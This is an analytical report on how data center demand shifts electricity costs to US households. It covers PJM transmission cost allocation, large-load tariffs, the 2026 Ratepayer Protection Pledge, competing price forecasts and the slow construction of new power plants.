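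*Connection Costs*, a 2025 brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists, identified 130 transmission projects in seven states that were needed only to connect data centers, at a cost of about $4.36 billion. The projects came from plans that utilities presented to PJM in 2024. Virginia had 60 projects costing $2.0 billion, and Ohio had 37 costing $1.3 billion. Utilities described only six of the 130 as paid for by the customer. Jacobs (2026), in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, extended the count to eight states, with $4.6 billion for 2024 and $3.1 billion for 2025.

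These are construction costs, which customers repay over decades. At the 12 percent used in the example, $7.7 billion of projects would cost customers about $0.9 billion in the first year after they were all finished, compared with the $6.3 billion that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers in the latest capacity auction. Regional lines could cost more. Maryland's consumer advocate counts more than $22 billion of them, which it says PJM approved overwhelmingly because of forecast data center demand. At 12 percent, they would add about $2.6 billion a year.

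The counts also leave out what data centers pay toward transmission. In the example where customers share the upgrade and divide costs by energy use, the Union's method would count the full $12 million as a cost passed on to others, even though the data center pays $14.7 million. The brief argues that this money may not reach households. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, told regulators that revenue from data centers lowers rates only for its largest class of customers. If everyone shares the new costs but only one class benefits from the new revenue, households pay more even when the data center's payments cover the costs it creates.

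### The case that data centers pay more than they cost

The best-known estimate that data centers pay more than they cost to serve comes from *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy E3. Amazon commissioned the study, provided data and reviewed the results before publication. The study compared Amazon's electricity payments with the marginal cost of serving its data centers at utilities in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. It projected a surplus of $33,500 per megawatt in 2025, or about $3.4 million for a typical 100-megawatt site, which could rise to $6.1 million per site by 2030.

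The $3.4 million surplus is a small margin. A 100-megawatt data center with a load factor of 80 percent uses about 700 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $60 million at the average industrial price. The surplus is about 6 percent of that, so if E3 underestimated the cost of service by more than about 6 percent, other customers would be subsidizing the data center.

*Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a later E3 study for the data center developer CloudHQ, shows that the result is sensitive to the cost of power. It modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in Dominion's territory in Virginia, assuming that the grid had no spare capacity and that the utility had to build new plants and lines. Over the life of the equipment, the data center paid $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, a net benefit of $37 million. With cheaper sources of power,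 the benefit rose to $166 million. With sources that cost 16 percent more than in the main case, other customers faced a $92 million shortfall.

### Which costs a data center causes

Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. The E3 studies cover one site at a time, which can miss costs that several sites create together. Suppose a region has room for 900 megawatts, and ten 100-megawatt data centers apply to connect. Studied alone, each seems to need no new regional lines, but all ten together need a line that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Charging the tenth data center for the whole line would be arbitrary, but if none of them paid, other customers would have to.

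Bertolacini and colleagues say their study doesn't focus on wholesale prices or regional transmission and leaves out recent changes in PJM's capacity prices. Their results therefore don't rule out that data centers raise other customers' bills through the capacity auction.

The Union's method is more reliable for connections than for regional lines, because a substation built to connect a data center wouldn't exist without that data center. In a 2024 case in Virginia, the commission's staff concluded that a $23 million project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time" without the data center that had asked for it. Households were still due to pay about half the cost under the utility's existing rates.

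It is harder to say who makes a regional line necessary. PJM's $5 billion plan also replaced power from plants that were closing, and new lines make the grid more reliable for everyone. Martin and Peskoe accept that other customers benefit, but object that PJM designed its formula for lines that serve the public broadly, not for lines built largely to serve a few companies.

### If the demand never comes

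Sharing costs looks much worse for households if the data center doesn't open. In the table, they pay $4.8 million to $6 million more a year than they would without the project. Utilities call this a stranded cost. The risk is greatest where data centers would make up most of a utility's sales. Indiana Michigan Power expects them to raise its peak from 2,800 to 7,000 megawatts, so if they all left, the remaining customers would pay for a system more than twice the size they need.

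Regulators can reduce the loss from a stranded investment but can't eliminate it. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists securitization as one tool. The utility replaces the stranded investment with low-interest bonds, which customers repay.

Regional cost sharing can also spread the loss to other states. If a utility in Ohio builds regional lines for data centers that never open, PJM still divides half the cost among all its utilities. Ohio's share would have grown with the new demand, but without that demand, utilities elsewhere pay most of that half. Neighboring utilities raised this objection when AEP Ohio proposed special terms for data centers. Those terms would protect AEP Ohio's customers, but not customers in Maryland or New Jersey.

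### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for very large new customers, which the state commission approves in public. Bertolacini and colleagues cite figures showing that 25 utilities in 19 states had tariffs specifically for data centers by early 2026, and that commissions had approved 18 of those tariffs in 2024 and 2025. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026) gives a broader count, including proposals and general service rules, of 65 at 57 utilities by November 2025.

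Dominion's new tariff, called GS-5, has most of the common terms. AEP Ohio's original proposal shows how another utility approached the minimum bill.

| Term | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bill | The customer pays for a set share of the power it reserved, even if it uses less | AEP Ohio's proposal: 90 percent |
| Contract length | The customer owes the minimum for a fixed number of years | GS-5: 14 years; AEP Ohio's proposal: 10 years |
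| Collateral | The utility holds cash or a guarantee in case the customer stops paying | GS-5: most of the first year's bill, or more for customers with weak credit |
| Exit fee | A customer who leaves early pays a lump sum | GS-5: the minimum charges for the 14-year contract |
| Reduced capacity | The customer can give up part of its reservation if it gives notice | GS-5: 20 percent after 36 months' notice, or 50 percent with a replacement customer |

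Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts at $10 per kilowatt per month, or $12 million a year, but uses only 40 megawatts. It would pay $4.8 million a year without a minimum bill, but $10.8 million if it had to pay for at least 90 percent of the capacity it reserved, leaving a much smaller shortfall for other customers to cover.

There is little evidence yet on how these tariffs perform, because most are new and the published results come from models. Bertolacini and colleagues estimate that if their hypothetical data center never opened, other customers would lose $57 million under GS-5, compared with $415 million under Dominion's previous rates. They assume nobody would reuse the abandoned plants and lines, which probably overstates the loss, since Dominion could find another customer or sell the capacity in PJM.

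The estimate also assumes that the customer pays the exit fee. If the developer went bankrupt, the utility might collect little beyond the collateral, which is roughly a year's bill. Developers are most likely to fail at the same time. Fifty abandoned sites of this size would cost other customers about $2.9 billion even if every developer paid its exit fee.

Even if a data center stayed for a full 14-year contract, the utility in the earlier example would recover only $35 million of the $100 million it spent on the upgrade. If the data center then left, other customers would have to repay the remaining $65 million.

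Jacobs, the analyst who did the Union's count, calls security deposits a half-measure. They make sure the utility gets paid, but the cost of connecting the data center still goes into everyone's rates. A minimum bill has the same weakness if the underlying rate is too low, because the data center then pays less than its share for 14 years. To fix this, a commission has to change both the contract terms and how it divides costs. Martin and Peskoe still prefer tariffs to special contracts because outsiders can examine a tariff and challenge it again in later rate cases.

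### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. President Trump's proclamation, published as the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), says that data centers "will not increase household electricity costs." The companies promise to:

- build, bring or buy the new generation their data centers need
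- pay for all new power delivery upgrades that serve their data centers
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power
- invest and hire in the communities where they build
- work with grid operators on reliability, and make backup generators available in emergencies where possible.

The proclamation sets no penalties, deadlines or reporting rules, and assigns no agency to check compliance. It doesn't specify which upgrades "service" a data center. A company could pay for its own substation, leave the cost of a regional line to PJM's formula, and plausibly say it had kept its word. The companies promise to negotiate rates "voluntarily," but state commissions set those rates, and a utility can propose any division of costs it expects a commission to accept.

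By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, 55 of them utilities, had signed the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, according to Fortune (2026). The White House now lists more than 300 organizations on its page for the pledge. It argues that this answers doubts about enforcement because everyone who sets, charges or pays power prices has signed up. Having utilities sign makes the pledge easier to carry out, because they can propose the new rates themselves, but it doesn't oblige them to.

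On the day Duke Energy signed the federal data center pledge, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked the company to turn its promise into enforceable protections (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*). Jacobs writes that Exelon, which also signed the pledge, has said in an agreement with Amazon and other data center companies that it will keep seeking to spread transmission costs across all customers.

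On September 16, the House passed a bill that would write part of the pledge into law as an option for states. The version described in Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* would require state regulators to consider making data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, but states could decline. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts thought the Senate was unlikely to pass the bill before the November elections.

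FERC has more power over transmission costs. In June 2026 it ordered PJM and the other regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large customers. It wants PJM to adopt a standard agreement that makes these customers bear the costs and risks of the grid upgrades they need, according to the law firm Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Commissioner Judy Chang warned that agreements negotiated case by case may not protect other customers, as the law firm Orrick notes in *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). The orders don't cover the Southeast or most of the West.

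Maryland's consumer advocate has asked FERC to stop charging Maryland customers for lines that serve data centers in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. If FERC agrees, those costs would shift to customers in those three states, and their state commissions would still have to decide how much the data centers should pay.

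## How forecasts of price increases are built, and how they have fared

The amount of money at stake in these disputes depends on how much data center demand arrives and what it costs to supply. Published forecasts run from a 1.5 to 5 percent increase in some customers' bills to a 79 percent increase in one state's wholesale price. They differ partly because the forecasters measured different things and made different assumptions about how much demand will arrive, whether companies can build power plants to meet it, what natural gas will cost, and how much of a wholesale increase will reach retail customers.

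### From requests to a demand forecast

A demand forecast usually starts with the requests that developers send to utilities, which far exceed what developers will build. American Electric Power, whose territory includes parts of Texas and Virginia, said customers had committed to 24 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, 18 of them from data centers (S&P Global, 2025). Requests to the company totaled 190 gigawatts, five times the size of its existing system.

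Forecasters have to cut down utilities' lists of proposed projects. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues point out that developers may ask several utilities about the same project while looking for the best deal, so the combined lists can count it more than once. Other projects fall through or open late, and those that open use less power than they requested.

These discounts multiply, so moderate disagreements about each one produce very different totals. Suppose developers request 100 gigawatts. A forecaster who removes 10 percent as duplicates, expects 70 percent of the rest to open, and assumes the data centers that open use 80 percent of the power they requested gets an average draw of about 50 gigawatts. A forecaster who removes 30 percent, expects 40 percent of the rest to open, and assumes 60 percent use gets about 17 gigawatts.

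In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with FERC. In 2022, these forecasts projected that the national summer peak would grow by 24 gigawatts over the next five years. The figure rose to 38 gigawatts in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. Data centers account for about 90 of the 166 gigawatts.

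Wilson and colleagues, who wrote the report for the consultancy Grid Strategies, think the 90 gigawatts is about 25 gigawatts too high. The investment bank TD Cowen projected 65 gigawatts of new data center demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments, and the research company Cleanview was tracking about 60 gigawatts of scheduled projects. However, TD Cowen's projection dates from mid-2024, and Cleanview may not track every project, so the overestimate could be smaller.

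The filings also show total electricity use growing by 5.7 percent a year and peak demand by only 3.7 percent, which implies a load factor of 96 percent for the new demand. Dominion's large data centers had a load factor of 82 percent in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80 percent. Some of the gap is legitimate because customers are adding off-peak uses, such as electric heating in New York. But Wilson and colleagues suspect that some forecasters assume large customers run at close to full power all the time. Assuming a load factor of 96 percent for a data center that has one of 82 percent overstates its electricity use by about a sixth.

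National projections for 2030 have also risen. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts data centers at 9 to 17 percent of US electricity use, 60 percent higher than EPRI's previous range. Berkeley Lab projects 9.5 to 15 percent (Marshall, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026). Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) uses 10 percent in its main case and 14 percent in its high case.

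These percentages are hard to compare with the utilities' gigawatt figures. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) reports EPRI's scenarios for 2030 as peak loads of 45, 71 and 94 gigawatts, up from 21 or 22 in 2024, but these figures match EPRI's percentages only if they are average loads. At a load factor of 80 percent, a 94-gigawatt peak would mean about 660 TWh a year, which would be 17 percent of national use only if the country used less electricity than it does now.

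At Dominion's load factor, the 90 gigawatts of growth that utilities forecast equals about 74 gigawatts of average demand, roughly the growth in EPRI's highest scenario. TD Cowen's 65 gigawatts equals about 53, close to the growth in EPRI's middle scenario.

In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast of peak demand in the summer of 2027 from about 164 to about 160 gigawatts, partly because it had screened proposed data centers more strictly, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). On the steep part of PJM's latest demand curve for capacity, a 4-gigawatt change in peak demand changes the price by roughly $270 per megawatt-day. But PJM had already held its capacity auction for that summer in December 2025. The lower forecast would have removed more than half of the 6,600-megawatt shortage in that auction, but the price would probably still have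 reached the ceiling.

### Models with and without new power plants

Forecasters use a model to turn a demand forecast into a price. A dispatch model starts with a fixed list of power plants and selects the cheapest ones that can meet demand in each hour. A capacity expansion model also adds plants, batteries and transmission lines wherever they lower the total cost.

The choice between them can matter more than the demand figure. EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) models a high-demand case for 2027 in which companies can build no plants beyond those they had already planned. In that case, Texas gas plants generate 37 TWh more than in the main forecast, an average of about 4 gigawatts, and the wholesale price is $37 per megawatt-hour higher.

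*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* describes a similar test with a model that can add plants and lines. The researchers, at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, placed 5 gigawatts of new demand at six sites in Texas. The average wholesale price rose by only $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour, depending on the site. The two models also differ in other ways, such as gas prices and the treatment of price spikes, but those differences probably explain only part of the eightfold gap between their results.

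A simplified example shows how each assumption changes the forecast. A region uses 50 gigawatts on average. Its retail price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Half of that is the wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour, and the other half pays for wires and programs. Developers request 20 gigawatts for data centers, but the forecaster expects the data centers to use an average of 4.8 gigawatts by 2030. Without new power plants, each extra gigawatt of use raises the wholesale price by $2 per megawatt-hour. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

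| Assumption | Added average demand (GW) | Wholesale price increase ($ per MWh) | Retail price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, no new plants | 4.8 | 9.60 | 10% |
| Every request opens and runs at full power | 20 | 40.00 | 40% |
| Data centers draw 6.4 GW instead of 4.8 | 6.4 | 12.80 | 13% |
| Gas costs $0.50 more per million British thermal units | 4.8 | 13.10 | 13% |
| Extra sales also help pay for the wires | 4.8 | 9.60 | 5% |
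| Companies finish 1 GW of new plants by 2030 | 4.8 | 7.60 | 8% |
| Companies build as many plants as pay for themselves at $54 per MWh | 4.8 | 4.00 | 4% |
| The same, and every request opens at full power | 20 | 4.00 | 4% |

In the last two rows, building another plant is profitable whenever the price is above $54, so the price settles at $54 however much demand is added. If companies can build freely, the cost of a new plant determines the price, and an error in the demand forecast hardly matters. If they can't, the same error can quadruple the estimated price increase. Most real cases are in between, so forecasts depend heavily on the assumed speed of construction.

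The cost of a new plant is uncertain too. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues report that gas turbines cost $1,000 to $1,400 per kilowatt for projects opening in 2026 and 2027, but $2,000 to $2,500 for projects opening in 2030. If owners recover 12 percent of that cost each year and the plant runs 60 percent of the time, the midpoints of the two ranges come to about $27 and $51 per megawatt-hour before fuel. A forecaster who uses the 2026–2027 midpoint could therefore underestimate the price needed to attract new gas plants by about $24 per megawatt-hour.

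### What the best-known forecasts measure

Researchers at North Carolina State University, Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions used a capacity expansion model to estimate how growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining would affect electricity costs in 2030. They divided the 48 contiguous states into 26 regions and compared the results with a future in which neither industry grows. *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026), NC State's announcement of the study, reports that costs would rise by 6 to 29 percent nationally and by up to 57 percent in some regions.

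The modeled increases are in wholesale prices, although the headline suggests they are in bills. Kay and colleagues estimate that energy makes up about half of the retail price, so NC State's national range becomes roughly 3 to 15 percent at retail. This conversion leaves out new grid costs and the savings from spreading existing grid costs over more electricity sales. It is also a poor guide to Virginia, which has one of the largest modeled increases, because the state's main utility owns power plants.

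The same team, Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues, estimated in 2025 in *data center growth could increase electricity bills* that growth through 2030 would raise the average cost of generation by 8 percent. The two results are compatible because the 2025 estimate averages the cost of all the power, while the wholesale price follows the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, which rises faster.

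In NC State's model, spreading data centers more evenly across the country substantially lowers the price increase in places like Virginia but barely changes the national average. Restoring federal incentives for renewable power would reduce costs. The results depend heavily on the price of natural gas.

Kay and colleagues argue that the team's earlier work should have tracked individual projects instead of assuming fixed growth rates. Their own forecast uses Cleanview's list of individual planned data centers through 2028. Because it is a dispatch model, supply changes only through the additions and closures that EIA expects. They justify this by noting that new power plants wait more than five years for a grid connection.

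In the moderate cases, modeled wholesale prices in 2028 are about 20 percent higher than without data centers, and in the extreme case they are 50 percent higher. The extreme case assumes that every announced data center opens and runs at full power all the time, which Kay and colleagues call highly improbable. In some hours of that case, the modeled power plants can't meet demand. The moderate cases leave out 40 percent of the announced new capacity and assume lower, industry-reported rates of use. In further tests where companies build no more wind power and only a half or a quarter of the planned solar, the same data center demand raises the cost of generation substantially more.

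The claim that Texas wholesale prices could rise by nearly 80 percent comes from EIA's high-demand case. The increase is the difference between two EIA forecasts for 2027, not a change from today's prices. The lower one is EIA's main forecast, which already includes rapid data center growth, so the $37 increase is the effect of demand growing even faster. The Texas researchers cite the result as the effect of data center growth, and Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues describe it as what would happen if demand grew twice as fast as forecast. But EIA raised the growth rate by about half, from 10 to 15 percent a year in Texas and from 3.2 to 4.7 percent in PJM, according to Utility Dive.

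The 79 percent increase also depends on a limited number of hours. The highest modeled prices came in late summer, when demand peaks and the wind is weak. The Texas grid also has few connections to neighboring grids. In its earlier scenarios for 2025, EIA (2024) assumed that some large customers in Texas would cut their use whenever the wholesale price passed $100 per megawatt-hour. If data centers did that in 2027, the increase would probably be much smaller.

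Prices in PJM rise by only 4 percent, or $2.60 per megawatt-hour, in the same case. EIA assumed that the extra demand would raise the price of gas for power plants everywhere by about $0.50 per million British thermal units. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour, so that assumption adds about $3.50 per megawatt-hour whenever such a plant sets the price, which could account for the entire increase in PJM. The estimate also covers energy but not capacity, although data centers have affected PJM's prices mostly through capacity.

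### From new demand to a household price in Texas

The Texas study goes further than the others by estimating what households would pay. It assumes that all 371 announced data centers, with 38.9 gigawatts of capacity, are running at about 90 percent of capacity by 2030. The household price would then rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour during the high-demand season from May to October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The average wholesale price would rise from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, and Texas would need $32 billion of new transmission.

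S&P Global expected data centers in Texas to draw about 9.7 gigawatts in 2025. The state's grid operator projects 23 gigawatts of data center load in 2035, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*.

But the increase does not shrink in proportion to demand. The wholesale part is 1.12 cents with all of the announced capacity and still 0.67 cents with only a quarter of it. As in the last two rows of the earlier example, once the grid needs new plants, prices have to cover their cost, whether it needs a few or many.

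The location of the new plants matters more. The main case allows new gas plants only where gas plants already exist. If companies can also build them next to data centers, the household increase falls to 0.92 cents, split almost evenly between wholesale prices and transmission. The conclusion that wholesale prices matter much more than the grid therefore depends partly on limiting where plants can go.

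Texas divides transmission costs according to customers' demand at four summer peaks. If data centers avoided using power at those peaks, other customers would pay for more of the new lines, and the household increase would be 1.87 cents.

The estimate is weakest in how it treats extreme prices. The researchers capped prices at $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the limit on offers in the Texas market. New plants in the model earn much of their income in the few hours when prices would exceed that cap, so the published wholesale increase is about $11 per megawatt-hour, compared with $24 to $27 without the cap. When the researchers modeled Texas's actual rules for paying plants during shortages, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather, but 2.34 to 2.89 cents with weather from 2019 to 2022.

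The model assigns a full year of each new plant's cost to six months, which probably overstates the price increase over a whole year. For May to October 2021, the model's average price was within 2 percent of the actual average, but its daily prices matched poorly. The researchers say their results are not forecasts of actual bills.

### Rhodium's outlook for 2035

Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues at Rhodium Group expect retail prices to keep rising significantly over the next five years, but they don't estimate by how much. Their numerical result is for 2035 and compares two cases. In their baseline, data center demand is equivalent to 12 percent of US generation. In the other case, it grows about 25 percent faster than expected and is equivalent to 18 percent.

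Total system costs are 13 to 15 percent higher in the faster case. The larger data center share implies about 7 percent more electricity generation nationwide, so costs rise by about twice the percentage that sales do. Household bills rise by around 3 percent, while commercial customers' rates fall by around 3 percent. Data centers count as commercial customers and buy power relatively cheaply, so part of the fall in commercial rates may only reflect a change in the mix of customers.

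| Forecast | What it measures | Compared with | New plants in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC State | Wholesale price, 2030 | No data center growth | Added where they lower costs | 6% to 29% higher; up to 57% in some regions |
| Blackhurst and colleagues | Average generation cost, 2030 | No data center growth | Added where they lower costs | 8% higher |
| Kay and colleagues | Wholesale price, 2028 | No data centers | Only those EIA expects | 20% to 50% higher |
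| EIA | Wholesale price, 2027 | EIA's main forecast | Only those already planned | 79% higher in Texas, 4% in PJM |
| *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* | Household price, May to October 2030 | Texas without the announced data centers | Added where they lower costs | 1.64 cents per kWh higher |
| Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues | Household bills, 2035 | Slower data center growth | Added over time | About 3% higher |

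Most of these forecasts compare future prices with what they would be without data centers, and none measures a change from today's prices. If falling gas prices lowered the Texas wholesale price by a third while data centers raised it by 43 percent, customers would see almost no change, and the forecast of the data centers' effect could still be right. Nobody can observe a future without data centers, so forecasts that use this baseline cannot be checked directly against actual prices. Forecasts of demand, fuel and next year's prices are easier to test.

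### Forecasts and outcomes

Utilities have forecast growth in electricity use that has mostly not happened yet. Utility Dive noted in late 2025 that many utilities were still reporting relatively flat deliveries. Utilities' 2025 filings imply that national electricity use will be 32 percent higher in 2030. In the main forecast behind its high-demand case, EIA expected increases of only 1.9 percent in 2026 and 2.5 percent in 2027. If EIA is right, use would have to grow by about 8 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' total. It last grew that fast in the 1950s, when growth averaged 8.5 percent a year.

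This suggests that the utilities' schedule is too fast, but the demand may still be real, since data centers take years to build and many of the projects behind the forecasts are due after 2027. Forecasters have also underestimated demand. EPRI raised its range for 2030 by 60 percent, and in 2022 utilities expected only a fraction of the growth they now plan for.

Forecasts of wholesale prices can also be wrong because gas prices and the weather can outweigh the effect of new demand. Near the end of 2025, EIA expected the average wholesale price to be $47 per megawatt-hour that year, 23 percent more than in 2024, and $51 in 2026, according to Utility Dive. Most of 2025 had already passed, so only the 2026 figure was a full-year forecast. EIA attributed the 2026 increase mainly to Texas, where it expected prices at the main northern trading hub to rise by 45 percent because of spikes on summer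 afternoons.

Gas has been cheaper in 2026 than many people expected, though the full-year result isn't in yet. In the spring, Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues wrote that most factors would push gas prices up, and that EIA expected higher average prices in both 2026 and 2027. By August, gas had become cheaper instead, and wholesale power prices in the East and Midwest were low. One cheap summer doesn't refute a five-year outlook, but it shows that a price forecast for a single year can miss because of gas even when the demand forecast behind it is good.

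Short-term forecasts are easier to make when the price is already fixed. After the capacity auction for 2026/27, PJM (2025) expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5 to 5 percent from the year before. The capacity price had increased by $59 per megawatt-day in most of the region. Calculated as for the 2028/29 price, this increase adds about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at a load factor of 60 percent and 0.6 cents at 40 percent, or 2 to 3 percent of the average household price, which is within PJM's range. In the Baltimore area and Dominion's territory, the previous year's prices had been much higher, at $466 and $444 per megawatt-day, and PJM correctly noted that some customers there could see their rates fall.

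Actual bills are a less precise test because household prices since June 2026, when the new capacity price took effect, also reflect cheaper gas, a hot August and new grid charges. The 3.4 percent national increase in the year to August also includes many places that pay nothing for PJM's capacity.

PJM's expectations about supply have fared worse. In July 2025 it announced that power companies were responding to high capacity prices, citing 2,669 megawatts of new and expanded plants in the 2026/27 auction. Owners had also withdrawn plans to close another 1,100 megawatts of plants. Two auctions later, with the price almost unchanged, new and expanded plants supplied only 525 megawatts.

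## Why new power plants arrive slowly

PJM's capacity price first jumped in July 2024. A company that decided that month to build a gas plant would probably not have it running before 2030, judging by the utility plans that Lahvis and colleagues cite. A data center takes two to three years to build. Even a very large one can start drawing power within 12 to 18 months, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026).

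PJM once had enough spare capacity to cover such a gap. Between 2011 and 2023, owners closed about 54 gigawatts of power plants, many of them old coal units. New gas plants replaced much of that capacity, and demand barely grew. By the time data center demand began rising quickly in 2024, most of the surplus was gone.

### From a plan to a running plant

A developer needs a grid connection, permits, equipment and money before construction can finish. The table gives recent time estimates from Lahvis and colleagues, PJM, and Berkeley Lab's July 2026 data, which the American Public Power Association summarizes. The stages overlap, so the times can't be added to get a total.

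| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection, from request to signed agreement | Well over 3 years (national median, 2025); 7.4 years (average for gas plants in PJM) |
| Planning and permits | At least 3.5 years for gas and nuclear plants; 2 to 8 years for solar, wind and batteries |
| Delivery of gas turbines and large transformers | 3 to 4 years, up from 18 months |
| Whole schedule for PJM's standard gas plant | 44 months, up from 24 |

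A connection study determines whether the existing lines can carry a new plant's output and which upgrades its developer must pay for. PJM used to study projects one at a time, in the order they applied. When one dropped out, the upgrades that later projects needed could change, so PJM had to redo their studies. In the late 2010s, PJM received so many speculative applications that this process could not keep up.

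PJM now studies projects in groups and asks for a larger deposit at each stage. The first group began in January 2024 with 306 projects, and 130 were left for the last of three rounds. The rounds took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). By February 2026, 84 projects totaling 14,375 megawatts had finished. PJM expects new applications to take one to two years.

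The national interconnection queue (the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid) shrank from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 at the end of 2025. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

The queue has shrunk mainly because developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025, so a shorter queue doesn't mean that companies are building more. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn. Developers withdraw more than 40 percent of capacity even after signing a connection agreement for it.

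Permits are one reason new power plants arrive slowly. PJM says projects totaling about 57 gigawatts have finished its studies and have signed agreements or can sign them, but many aren't moving ahead. Since 2020, developers have canceled agreements for about 24 gigawatts, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas plants. When developers asked PJM to change their deadlines between 2023 and 2025, 29 percent cited permits and 23 percent cited supply chains. PJM also points to an estimate from Columbia University that at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects fail while developers are seeking local approval.

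PJM concludes that permits and equipment have replaced its own studies as the main source of delay. It has an interest in that conclusion, and evidence in its report partly contradicts it. Most projects had to apply between 2015 and 2021 to open by June 2027, so earlier study delays still limited what owners could offer in the latest auctions. Connection costs can also end a project after the study is finished. A gas plant of about 1,500 megawatts left PJM's queue because its estimated connection costs were high, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*.

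### Turbines, transformers and money

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines. In July 2026, GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts under contract and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In the previous quarter, it shipped 3 gigawatts and signed contracts for 20, according to EUCI.

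Of the 116 gigawatts, 53 are firm orders and the rest are reservations. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that the company plans to build 20 gigawatts a year by late 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At those rates, the existing contracts would fill its production capacity until about the end of 2030. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy had a backlog of about 60 gigawatts and no free slots until its 2028 fiscal year.

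*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for a new turbine at five to seven years, longer than PJM's estimate. The difference may be partly because manufacturers charge extra for earlier delivery, so the wait varies by buyer. The wait could also shorten if buyers give up their reservations. Manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they built too many factories in past booms, and GE Vernova's chief executive says it is too early to know when the company will sell its 2032 slots. More recently, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*, from Industrial Info Resources, reports that the company's orders have been strong but slower.

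Solar farms and batteries don't need turbines, but like gas plants, they need transformers to raise their output to the transmission line's voltage.

The cost of gas plants has kept rising. By early 2026, some estimates for combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to generate more power, had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt, according to Lahvis and colleagues. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would cost about $3 billion. The longer schedule adds to the cost because the developer pays interest for years before the plant earns anything.

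For the 2028/29 auction, PJM estimated that a combined-cycle plant costing $1,419 per kilowatt would need $813 per megawatt-day in its first year. The auction's price ceiling is $325, but plants also earn money from selling energy. After subtracting those earnings, the consultancy Brattle estimated in 2025 that a new gas plant would need between less than $200 and slightly more than $350 in low-cost cases, and between nearly $400 and more than $500 in high-cost cases. The ceiling is therefore high enough for some low-cost plants but not for high-cost ones, and costs have risen since those estimates.

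### Why a high price brought 525 megawatts

PJM's 2028/29 auction included 525 megawatts of new supply, down from 774 the year before. New plants provided 317 megawatts and upgrades provided 208. Coal plant owners offered 3,541 megawatts less than in the previous auction, mainly because they plan to close plants.

PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year, but its standard gas plant takes 44 months to build, so the only new plants owners could offer were those already well under way. PJM says companies made the investment decisions behind the previous auction's supply under the market conditions of 2021. Its auction that year cleared at $50 per megawatt-day.

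The 525 megawatts are therefore weak evidence of how much capacity the high prices since 2024 will eventually bring. Applications are slightly better evidence. By late April 2026, developers had applied to connect 811 projects, totaling about 220 gigawatts, in the first regular round of PJM's new process. If 13 percent of that capacity gets built, the same share as in the past, PJM will gain about 29 gigawatts, mostly in the 2030s.

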